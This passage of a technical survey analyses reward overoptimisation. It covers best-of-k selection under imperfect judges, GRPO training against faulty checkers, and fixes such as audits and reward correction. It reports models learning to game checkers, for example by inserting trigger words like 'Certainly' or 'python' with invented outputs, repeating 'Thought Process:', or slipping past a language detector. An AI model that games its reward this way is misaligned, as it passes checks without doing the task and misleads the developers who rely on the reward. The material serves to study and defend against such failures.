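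For finite $k$ there is no equally simple formula, but Halder and Pehlevan derive a series that is accurate when $t$ is large:

$$\text{error} \approx \Delta_T^2 + s^2 - \frac{C_1}{t}\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right) + \frac{C_2}{t^2}\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)\left(1-\frac{2}{k}\right) - \frac{C_3}{t^3}\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)\left(1-\frac{2}{k}\right)\left(1-\frac{3}{k}\right)$$

The coefficients are

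$$C_l = 2\Delta_T\Delta_R + s^2 + (l-1)\Delta_R^2$$

The first correction is the benefit of selection, and it lowers the error if $C_1$ is positive. The second correction raises the error by an amount that grows with the square of the distance to the judge's target. The second correction is zero for two answers and approaches its full size more slowly than the first, so as the number of answers grows, the error can fall at first and then rise.

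In the example, $C_1 = 1$, $C_2 = 10$ and $C_3 = 19$. The table compares mild selection at $t = 15$ with best-of-$k$ selection by the same judge.

| Answers drawn | Error at $t = 15$ | Error under best-of-$k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.967 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.965 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.969 | 2.7 |
| Unlimited | 0.973 | 9.0 |

The middle column uses the series, except for the last row, which is exact. For three answers, the series differs from the true value, which is closer to 0.967, because the factors of $k$ in the third correction are only approximate.

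Keeping the first two corrections and setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives the best number of answers:

$$k = \frac{4}{3}\cdot\frac{t_*}{t_* - t}, \qquad t_* = \frac{3C_2}{C_1}$$

This is 2.7 in the example, which rounds to three. At temperatures above $t_*$, more answers always help. If the judge's target is close to the predictor's mean, $t_*$ is about 3. The series is unreliable at temperatures that low, so the formula does not predict a limit on useful sampling in this case.

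Differentiating with respect to $t$ instead gives the best temperature for a given number of answers:

$$t = 2\left(1 - \frac{2}{k}\right)\frac{C_2}{C_1}$$

This is 16 for ten answers and 20 for unlimited answers, where the exact optimum is 17. A worse judge has a larger $C_2$ and requires a higher temperature. At $t = 15$, choosing the wrong $k$ loses less than 0.01 as long as there are at least two answers, so the temperature matters far more than the number of answers.

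The same pattern appears without normal distributions or a quadratic score. For any loss $\ell$ and any score $r$ with average $\bar r$, selection changes the expected loss by approximately

$$\frac{k-1}{k}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, r)}{T} + \frac{(k-1)(k-2)}{2k^2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell, (r-\bar r)^2\big)}{T^2}$$

Mild selection helps if better answers score higher on average. Stronger selection can undo the gain if bad answers tend to have scores far from the average, as in Yano and colleagues' model of right and wrong answers.

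### The limits of always taking the top answer

Under best-of-$k$ selection, more draws make it likelier that some answer lies very close to the judge's target. As $k$ grows, the chosen answer approaches $\mu_R$, and the error approaches $(\mu_R - \mu_T)^2$, the judge's own squared error. This is 9 in the example. Unlimited hard selection therefore helps only if the judge is more accurate than the predictor:

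$$(\mu_R - \mu_T)^2 < \Delta_T^2 + s^2$$

In the example, the judge's target would have to be within 1 of the correct answer.

A perfect judge, with $\mu_R = \mu_T$, makes the error fall very quickly. Let $f$ be the predictor's density at the correct answer. The chance that all $k$ answers miss by more than a small distance $a$ is about $e^{-2kfa}$, and the mean squared distance of the nearest answer is then $1/(2k^2f^2)$. For a normal density this equals

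$$\frac{\pi s^2}{k^2}\,e^{\Delta_T^2/s^2}$$

With an unbiased predictor of variance 1, a hundred draws reduce the error from 1 to about 0.0003. If the predictor is off by two standard deviations, the error after a hundred draws is 55 times as large, because fewer draws land near the correct answer.

Once data are plentiful, more training data cannot match this speed, because most of the remaining error comes from the noise variance $\sigma^2$ in the predictor's answers, which further examples do not reduce. Halder and Pehlevan find that the advantage of extra draws shrinks as $\sigma$ grows. They interpret a larger $\sigma$ as a harder task.

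The $1/k^2$ law requires a correct answer that the draws can approach. When quality has no upper limit, the gain from selection grows slowly with $k$, even with a perfect judge. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) bounds the gain from perfect selection in the linear reward model by $\sqrt{2\log k}$ standard deviations of the true reward, or about 3.0 for a hundred draws.

### When the best judge is not the teacher

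A judge with exactly the teacher's weights is best when selection is hard and there are many draws. Milder selection moves the answers only part of the way to the judge's target, so if the predictor's mean is too low, a judge whose target is too high can compensate and give better results than one with the teacher's weights.

Suppose the correct answer is 10 and the predictor's mean is 9. At $t = 2$ with unlimited draws, selection moves the average answer a third of the way towards the judge's target. A judge aiming at 10 brings the average to 9.33, while one aiming at 12 brings it to 10. Both judges leave the same variance, so the judge aiming at 12 gives the lower error.

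In general, the best target lies beyond the correct answer by $t$ times the predictor's shortfall. For finite $k$, Halder and Pehlevan's series gives

$$w_R = w_T + \frac{k}{k-2}\,t\,\frac{R}{1+R}\,w_T$$

The factor $R/(1+R)$ is the share of the correct answer that the predictor loses to shrinkage, so the best judge exaggerates the teacher's weights to offset this loss. The formula holds only when this correction is small. Applying the idea to language models would require knowing how the generator errs. Halder and Pehlevan suggest, as future work, training a classifier to find the generator's systematic weaknesses.

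### Tests on school mathematics

Halder and Pehlevan tested their predictions on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The answers came from six language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each prompt contained eight worked examples.

One judge was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general language model that scored each solution from 0 to 10. It received either a minimal prompt or a detailed one that mentioned logical consistency and the accuracy of the final answer. One sample solution had an arithmetic slip in its working but a correct final answer, and the judge gave it 0 with the minimal prompt and 5 with the detailed one. The other judge, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, was trained to check each step of a solution.

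With Llama as the generator and Mistral as the judge, the error was lowest at a finite number of answers and a temperature above zero. The detailed prompt lowered the best temperature, as the theory predicts for a more accurate judge. The step-checking judge raised Llama's accuracy from 77% to 87%, while Mistral raised it by only about one percentage point. With the step-checking judge and hard selection, the error fell almost steadily as a power of $k$, but not as $k^{-2}$. Halder and Pehlevan attribute this to the generators rarely producing answers close to the correct one. If the density of generated answers near the correct one is proportional to their distance from it raised to the power $b$, the error falls as $k^{-2/(1+b)}$.

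They caution that these tests are qualitative and do not recover the theory's parameters. A solution to a GSM8K problem is either right or wrong, whereas an answer in the regression model can be wrong by any amount. Other theories also predict a best number of answers, so finding one does not distinguish the regression model from them.

### Guarantees without the regression model

Huang and colleagues make no assumption about how the judge's errors arise. They assume only that its mean squared error on the reference policy's answers is known and that rewards lie between 0 and some maximum $r_{\max}$. As before, $C$ limits the squared coverage coefficient of the good policy that the method is meant to match. Ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-$k$ falls short of that policy by at most

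$$\frac{r_{\max}\,C}{k} + \sqrt{k \cdot \text{MSE}}$$

once $k$ is somewhat larger than $C$. The first term is the risk that none of the draws is good enough. The second is the risk of choosing an overrated answer, and it comes from the limit of $\sqrt{k}$ on the coverage coefficient. The best $k$ balances the two and leaves a shortfall proportional to $\text{MSE}^{1/3}$.

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-$k$ can't improve on this rate in general. The best methods achieve $\text{MSE}^{1/2}$. If the mean squared error falls by a factor of 1,000, the guarantee improves tenfold for best-of-$k$ and about 32-fold for the best methods.

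In the regression model, the harm levels off at the judge's squared error, because every highly rated answer is close to the same target. Huang and colleagues' bound also covers judges that overrate only rare answers, for which the harm can keep growing with $k$.

Their alternative applies the $\chi^2$ penalty without training. It draws answers from the reference policy and accepts each with probability proportional to its weight under that penalty. Its guarantee does not get worse as the number of draws grows. They tested it on GSM8K with Phi-3-Mini as the generator and 8,192 draws. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-$k$ lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the alternative raised it by 0.9%. With a stronger reward model, both raised accuracy by about 12%. Huang and colleagues had tuned the alternative's penalty but not $k$.

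They suspect that the gap was often small because each answer was either right or wrong. The ideal policy then gives only the reference policy's correct answers and raises all their probabilities by the same factor. In this case, best-of-$k$ with a well-chosen $k$ is nearly optimal.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that whether best-of-$k$ is suboptimal depends on how success and the judge's error are measured. They measure success by win rate, which is how often the chosen answer is truly better than a fresh draw from the reference policy, and the judge's error by how often it misorders two such draws. Under these measures, best-of-$k$ with a well-tuned $k$ is optimal, and the $\chi^2$ method can be arbitrarily worse.

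Drawing too many answers still causes overoptimisation. Sriraman and Block prevent it by penalising only the part of an answer's probability that exceeds a set multiple of its reference probability. Win rate suits comparison data, but a disastrous answer lowers it no more than a slightly inferior one, so it would be a poor measure where rare failures do serious harm.

### Finding the point where selection turns harmful

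Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe the judge through the average true reward $q(u)$ of answers at percentile $u$ of the proxy reward. Best-of-$k$ then has an average true reward of

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,k\,u^{k-1}\,du$$

Suppose $q(u) = u - 0.6u^2$, which peaks at the 83rd percentile. The integral equals $k/(k+1) - 0.6k/(k+2)$, which rises from 0.300 for one draw to 0.409 for nine or ten, then declines towards 0.400. In the regression example, true quality peaks near the middle of the judge's ranking, so even two draws did not help under best-of-$k$.

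Khalaf and colleagues call the turning point the hacking threshold. Their claim that the true reward has at most one turning point for any bounded $q$ is too general. Suppose an answer is good if it lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 1%, and bad otherwise. The chance of choosing a good answer is 41% with one draw, 63% with three, 29% with 25 and 63% again with 100. A single peak is guaranteed if $q$ rises and then falls. Without that condition, a developer who finds one turning point cannot assume it is the only one.

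Their method for finding the threshold needs a calibration sample with true rewards, which could come from a more expensive judge. They tested several selection methods on small reward models trained to imitate a larger one, in some cases with 25% of the training labels reversed. Where the true reward rose and then fell, stopping at the best $k$ or softening the selection avoided the decline. Where the small model's rewards disagreed with the larger one's throughout, it was best not to select. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) includes this option in a rule that picks the $k$ with the highest lower confidence bound on the improvement, and uses a single draw if the data don't support any improvement.

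Yano and colleagues try to avoid using true rewards. They fit two overlapping normal distributions to the judge's scores and assume that the one with the higher mean contains the correct answers. They use the fit to estimate when the highest-scoring wrong answer will overtake the highest-scoring correct one, and stop sampling before then. The assumption fails on questions where the judge gives wrong answers higher scores on average, and those questions cannot be identified from the scores alone.

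## Reinforcement learning from a checker that makes mistakes

Many mathematical and programming tasks don't need raters or a reward model, because an automatic checker can give each answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. But checkers sometimes reject correct answers in unexpected formats and accept wrong programs whose bugs the tests miss. The damage depends more on whether the policy can learn to trigger these errors than on how often the checker makes them.

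### How GRPO learns from passes and fails

For each prompt, GRPO draws a group of answers from the current policy and scores them. It then computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of 1.73 and each fail −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

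### An equation for the share of wrong answers

Rad and colleagues describe a checker by two error rates. The true-positive rate, TPR, is the probability that a correct answer passes. The false-positive rate, FPR, is the probability that a wrong one does. Their difference is Youden's index, a statistic from 1950:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

A perfect checker has $J = 1$. A checker that passes correct and wrong answers at the same rate has $J = 0$, and one that passes wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones has a negative $J$.

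Let $p$ be the share of wrong answers to a prompt. The overall pass rate is then $q = \text{TPR} - Jp$, and the standard deviation of the rewards is $s = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. In a large group, the average advantages are

$$\frac{\text{TPR} - q}{s} = \frac{Jp}{s} \ \text{ for correct answers}, \qquad \frac{\text{FPR} - q}{s} = -\frac{J(1-p)}{s} \ \text{ for wrong ones.}$$

Suppose a single logit $z$ controls the share of wrong answers, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Raising $z$ increases the log-probability of a wrong answer at the rate $1-p$ and lowers that of a correct answer at the rate $p$. Weighting these rates by the advantages and the shares gives the average update to $z$:

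$$-p(1-p)\cdot\frac{J(1-p)}{s} - (1-p)\,p\cdot\frac{Jp}{s} = -\frac{J}{s}\,p(1-p)$$

Since $p$ changes by $p(1-p)$ per unit of $z$, the share of wrong answers follows

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every factor except $J$ is positive, so $J$ alone sets the direction. When $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out. When it is zero, nothing changes on average, and when it is negative, wrong answers take over. The exceptions are prompts that the policy always gets right or always gets wrong, where $p$ cannot move.

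### How noise affects the speed of learning

With a positive $J$, late progress depends on whether the checker ever rejects correct answers. If it does, the rewards keep varying even when nearly all answers are correct, and

$$p \approx \frac{\sqrt{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}}{\eta J t}$$

If it never does, the standard deviation shrinks along with $p$. Dividing by it magnifies the remaining differences, and the decline is faster:

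$$p \approx \frac{4}{\eta^2 J t^2}$$

Rad and colleagues summarise their result as "rate, not fate", because noise slows learning without changing where it ends. They estimate that $J = 0.5$ roughly doubles the number of steps. But the slowdown grows with the accuracy required. Suppose half the answers are wrong at the start and the checker misjudges 10% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so $J = 0.8$. According to the equation, getting down to 10% wrong answers takes 1.4 times as long as with a perfect checker, getting down to 1% takes 2.3 times as long, and getting down to 0.1% takes about six times as long.

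With a KL penalty, the harm from checker errors can persist however long training runs. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles at a fixed share of wrong answers. This share is below the reference policy's if $J$ is positive and above it if $J$ is negative. Exponential tilting gives a simple version of this result. Correct answers earn $J$ more than wrong ones on average, so tilting multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by $e^{-\beta J}$. If half the reference policy's answers are wrong and $\beta = 3$, a perfect checker ($J = 1$) lowers that share to 4.7%, but a checker with $J = 0.7$ lowers it only to 11%.

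Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs. They randomly flipped the results of the unit tests and used no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The table shows the averages over five runs of 1,410 steps.

| J | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed | Accuracy after training |
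|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicts. The runs were too short to show whether noisy training would eventually catch up.

At $J = 0.3$, failing correct answers did less harm than passing wrong ones. Rad and colleagues link this to the late decay rates, but those rates favour the checker that never fails a correct answer. The early speed, $J/s$, explains the result better. On a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the checker whose only mistake is failing correct answers passes few answers. The rewards therefore vary little, so $s$ is small and learning starts 2.3 times as fast as with the other checker. Once more than half the answers are correct, learning is faster with the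 other checker.

### A wrong answer that always passes

In this theory, all wrong answers have the same chance of passing, but in practice some may contain a trigger, which is any feature that makes the checker accept them.

An invented example has three types of answer. Correct answers make up 50% of the output and pass 90% of the time. Ordinary wrong answers make up 49% and pass 5% of the time. The remaining 1% are wrong answers that contain a trigger and always pass. The false-positive rate is $(0.49 \times 0.05 + 0.01 \times 1)/0.5 = 0.069$, so $J$ starts high, at 0.83.

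Let the share $x_i$ of each type follow replicator dynamics, a basic equation of natural selection:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Types with above-average rewards spread, and the others shrink. The solution is $x_i(t) \propto x_i(0)\,e^{r_i t}$, which is exponential tilting with $\beta = t$.

| $t$ | Accuracy | Share with the trigger | Pass rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 48% | 0.83 |
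| 3 | 91% | 2% | 84% | 0.60 |
| 6.3 | 96% | 4% | 90% | 0.00 |
| 20 | 87% | 13% | 91% | −0.10 |
| 39 | 50% | 50% | 95% | −0.10 |
| 80 | 2% | 98% | over 99% | −0.10 |

Accuracy $a$ changes at the rate $a(1-a)J$, so it peaks when $J$ reaches zero. $J$ falls because training removes the ordinary wrong answers first, leaving mostly those with the trigger, which pass more often than correct answers do. The pass rate rises throughout, even after accuracy starts to fall, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady progress and misses this overoptimisation.

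A rarer trigger only postpones the decline. If the trigger starts at 0.01% of the output instead of 1%, it reaches half the output at $t \approx 85$ instead of 39. A KL penalty with $\beta \approx 6$ would stop training near the peak, but choosing that value requires knowing the true accuracy.

The GRPO equation puts rare types at a further disadvantage. When each type has its own logit, the update to that logit is proportional to the type's share, so a rare trigger spreads much more slowly than under plain replicator dynamics. The same effect occurs among correct answers, where Rad and colleagues show that the most common kind gradually displaces the others, even though all earn the same reward.

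### When errors and correct answers earn the same reward

The collapse in the example depends on the checker rejecting 10% of correct answers. If it accepted all of them, correct answers and answers with the trigger would earn the same reward. Under replicator dynamics, their ratio would stay at 50 to 1, and accuracy would level off at 98%.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed this case for policies whose parameters affect many answers at once. Their checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and training follows the exact gradient of the pass rate. Let $v_C$, $v_E$ and $v_R$ be the gradients of the log-probability of giving a correct answer, an accepted error and a rejected answer. Let $h$ be the share of errors among accepted answers. This share grows exactly when

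$$(v_E - v_C)\cdot(v_C - v_R) + h\,|v_E - v_C|^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive when the parameter changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour errors over correct answers. The second term is never negative and matters more as accepted errors become more common.

If each of the three groups has its own logit, the first term is −1 and the second is $2h$. Errors then gain on correct answers only if they already make up more than half of the accepted answers. If the groups share parameters, errors can gain even when they make up less than half. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, errors started at 30% of accepted answers, and accuracy rose and then fell. When errors started at 10%, accuracy kept improving.

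A trigger may also be much easier to learn than the task. The researchers trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the correct last two digits. After GRPO, 99.4% of answers to test prompts passed, but only 2.2% were correct. Copying the hint passes the checker on every prompt, whereas a correct answer requires a new calculation for each one. The starting model had already learned from a mixture that included such errors, so it did not have to discover this shortcut.

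### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic checker errors on one task, adding and subtracting decimal numbers. They trained two models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, then used a correct checker to measure the models' accuracy on 500 new problems.

| Error during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
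| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random half of wrong answers pass | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random half of correct answers fail | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Correct answers in a common format fail | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Wrong answers within 10% of the truth pass | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Any answer containing "Certainly" passes | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Any answer containing "python" passes | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, though OLMo was still 13 points behind after training with a checker that rejected its correct answers half the time. Systematic rejections also delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to get past the language detector by inserting repeated English words. Both then improved at arithmetic.

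The checker did more harm when it systematically accepted certain wrong answers. When it accepted near misses, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50, so the advantages were close to zero and accuracy plateaued. When it accepted answers containing "Certainly", the models put the word at the start of mostly correct calculations, and accuracy again plateaued once nearly everything passed. When it accepted answers containing "python", the models wrote code-like text followed by an invented output, and accuracy collapsed.

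To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage of the answers that contain it, calculated with a correct checker. A positive value means these answers are better than average. They then trained a separate model for each of dozens of three-word trigger phrases. The outcome depended on both the phrase's conditional advantage and how often the phrase appeared before training, as these four cases show.

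| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

A common trigger that accompanies wrong answers earns many undeserved rewards early in training, when correct answers are still rare. With one such trigger, "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the prompt. A rarer trigger of this kind gives way to correct answers, which earn the same reward and soon become more common. A trigger that accompanies correct answers spreads with them, even if it is rare at first. Once every answer contains it, the checker passes them all and learning stops.

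The initial false-positive rate is therefore a poor predictor of how well training turns out. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided reward taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

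When the trigger "python" worked 80% of the time instead of always, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy initially fell, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger. These results fit the replicator model, in which correct answers eventually replace a trigger that passes less often than they do.

The main patterns held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, but not all of them held for a small model that had already learned to follow instructions. The "python" trigger had no effect on this model because it never wrote the word, but its accuracy usually collapsed when the checker accepted near misses.

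### Errors that real checkers make

Widely used mathematics checkers also make systematic errors. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote known correct answers without changing their meaning and gave them to four checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For the two configurations with the lowest acceptance rates, most rejections were due to whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. A policy can learn to avoid triggering these errors.

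Another checker had an exploitable fault. It accepted any number within 0.01% of the correct one, so it rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct number was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. Its average error rate does not show this threshold. Xin did not train a model against these checkers.

Language models used as checkers can have much easier triggers. *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 synthesis of 58 studies, describes a training run in which a judge accepted answers because they opened with a stock reasoning phrase. By the end, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

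Natural errors can also be fairly harmless. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) compared training on the original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, with a much larger set of extra tests. The original suite has about three tests per problem and lets some wrong programs through. Zhang preregistered the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. In the main experiment, Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO for 400 steps, with five runs per test suite.

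The training reward was 8.4 percentage points higher with the original tests than with the extra tests. Accuracy on held-out problems, which Zhang scored with extra tests, was only 0.20 points lower, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the loss. Zhang had set the largest acceptable loss in advance at 1.5 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow during training or in a preregistered extension to 800 steps.

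A close audit found that about half of these programs were truly wrong. Most of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty or the requirements were unclear. For the most persistent errors, the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. On the problem with the most such errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. No single trick worked across problems, and in groups where correct and wrong programs both passed, they earned the same reward. Zhang concludes that training selected existing mistakes without teaching the model to seek them out.

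The result comes from short training runs on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the extra tests gave a 1.6-point advantage on held-out problems whose original tests were known to be leaky. That analysis was exploratory, a few problems accounted for most of the difference, and the difference was not clearly reproduced in two other model families. A stronger model might also find a shared weakness that these models missed.

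### Why studies disagree about noise

Published estimates of how much noise training can tolerate vary widely. Part of the disagreement concerns which verdicts the noise flips together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, with the share of tests passed as the reward. In their main experiment, they reversed every test result in a whole group with probability $\varepsilon$. This reverses the sign of every advantage in the group without changing its size, so the expected advantage is

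$$(1-\varepsilon)A_i + \varepsilon(-A_i) = (1-2\varepsilon)A_i$$

The average direction of learning stays correct as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, much as random flips in pairwise comparisons preserve the order of two answers. For flip rates up to 20%, the final reward was within one percentage point of the noise-free result, and at 30% it was about two points lower. At flip rates of 40% and above, it fell sharply. These estimates are imprecise, and at 20% the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

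Flipping verdicts on individual answers does more harm than flipping whole groups at the same rate. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct. Reversing the whole group still gives them equal rewards, so the policy does not change. But if each verdict flips independently with probability 10%, 57% of such groups contain at least one flip, and training then favours some correct answers over others. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, a 10% rate gave a final reward of 0.883 with whole-group flips, 0.863 with flips of whole answers and 0.852 with flips of single tests, compared with 0.884 without noise. The last two figures come from only two runs each.

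The training setups also differ. *Checking the Checkers* reports that random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Its study used a fixed number of passes through the data and a KL penalty. A fixed number of passes stops a slow learner early, and a KL penalty can permanently lower the final accuracy, so large drops in accuracy are compatible with a positive $J$. The study also left out clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update. Restoring it in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about six points.

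The effect of noise also depends on the model. According to the synthesis, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 76% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% were reversed, even though $J$ was still 0.4. A positive average $J$ therefore does not guarantee that a neural network will train stably.

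In the opposite direction, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21 points on the same benchmark from random rewards, which have $J = 0$, compared with 29 points from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about whether clipping reinforced useful behaviors Qwen already had, whether its training data included the test problems, or whether strong models benefit for another reason. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so the evidence for noise tolerance may not apply to other models.

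Studies also use the word "noise" for different kinds of error. In one study that the synthesis covers, the answer key contained wrong answers that the model tended to give. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Such errors stay the same each time the question appears, so they do not average out as random flips do. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that the structure of the errors determines whether training slows, stalls or collapses, while their rate mainly affects how much harm they do within each case. This conclusion fits the theory and the controlled experiments better than any single limit on the acceptable error rate.

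### Correcting the checker's errors

If errors are random and the developer knows both error rates, the reward can be corrected to

$$\frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

The corrected reward averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Subtracting the group's average removes the FPR, so only the division by $J$ remains. This division must come after the division by the standard deviation, which would otherwise cancel it. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that a correction of this kind recovers the noise-free gradient exactly for a version of GRPO that omits the standard deviation, and approximately for ordinary GRPO. When $J$ is the same for all prompts, the correction acts like a higher learning rate. It cannot make a trigger less rewarding than a correct answer, because it treats all passing answers alike.

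Fixing exploitable errors requires information about which answers are correct. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone cannot provide this information, because the prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients would be the same whether an accepted answer was correct or wrong. Any method that relies only on this record could therefore suppress correct answers instead of errors.

They propose checking some accepted answers with a trusted source and training against the errors this finds. The update leaves out any component that would change how fast the pass rate grows, so the probability taken from errors goes to correct answers. On the digit task, accuracy was 2.2% under ordinary GRPO, 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The task had one obvious kind of error, so a small sample could represent the rest well. The guarantee assumes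 that the audits cover all the errors the policy makes.

Egashira and colleagues tried replacing the faulty checker with a correct one at regular intervals. For errors that had caused a plateau, using the correct checker once every ten steps restored most of the lost accuracy. With "python", accuracy still collapsed at that frequency, and they had to use the correct checker every second step to prevent the collapse. In most cases, the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

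## How well the models' assumptions fit real training from human feedback

The seven models share simplifications that make exact results possible. Most of them assume that the proxy stays fixed, that optimisation reaches its exact solution, that each prompt is a separate problem, and that errors in the feedback follow a simple pattern. Experiments on language models support some of these assumptions better than others, and many of the experiments also assume that a second reward model can serve as the true reward.

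### What makes the true reward peak

The best-known measurements of overoptimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used GPT-3 models. To avoid the cost of human labels, the researchers replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-$k$ selection, and tracked the policy's gold reward.

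Let $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and measure the gold reward from its starting value. The formulas that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}k}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

with separate constants $a$ and $b$ for each method. Under best-of-$k$, the gold reward peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and is back at its starting value at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Under reinforcement learning it peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and the whole gain is gone at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak.

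Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying out several. The one for reinforcement learning can't hold near the start, where its slope is infinite. They settled on the best-of-$k$ formula using up to 1,000 draws, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the gold reward peaked at a larger divergence and reached a higher value. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

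Independent, normally distributed error cannot produce such a peak, because the expected gold reward then rises linearly with the proxy score. The linear reward model with normally distributed features, for which $b$ is zero, cannot produce one either.

A peak does appear when the reward model is too simple for the true reward. In the earlier example where longer answers are better only up to a point, tilting raises the average true reward by $\beta - \beta^2/4$. The KL divergence is $\beta^2/2$, so $\beta = \sqrt{2}\,d$ and the gain is

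$$\sqrt{2}\,d - \frac{d^2}{2} = d\left(\sqrt{2} - \frac{d}{2}\right)$$

This has the same form as the best-of-$k$ formula, although it comes from tilting. Gao and colleagues also suspected that the decline came mainly from answers unlike the proxy's training data, such as excessively long ones. But the match is weak evidence for that cause, because almost any smooth curve looks quadratic near its peak.

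Several other faults lead to a rise and fall. Heavy-tailed errors do so under best-of-$k$ selection, as do wrong answers whose scores vary more than those of correct ones, and a checker with a trigger can too. The shape of the curve therefore doesn't identify the fault. A faulty proxy also doesn't always produce a peak. Khalaf and colleagues list steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery as other possibilities.

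### Later measurements

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still overoptimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used this method and two related ones to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the dataset's own. As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. Under weak penalties, many runs performed best after training on a quarter of the data.

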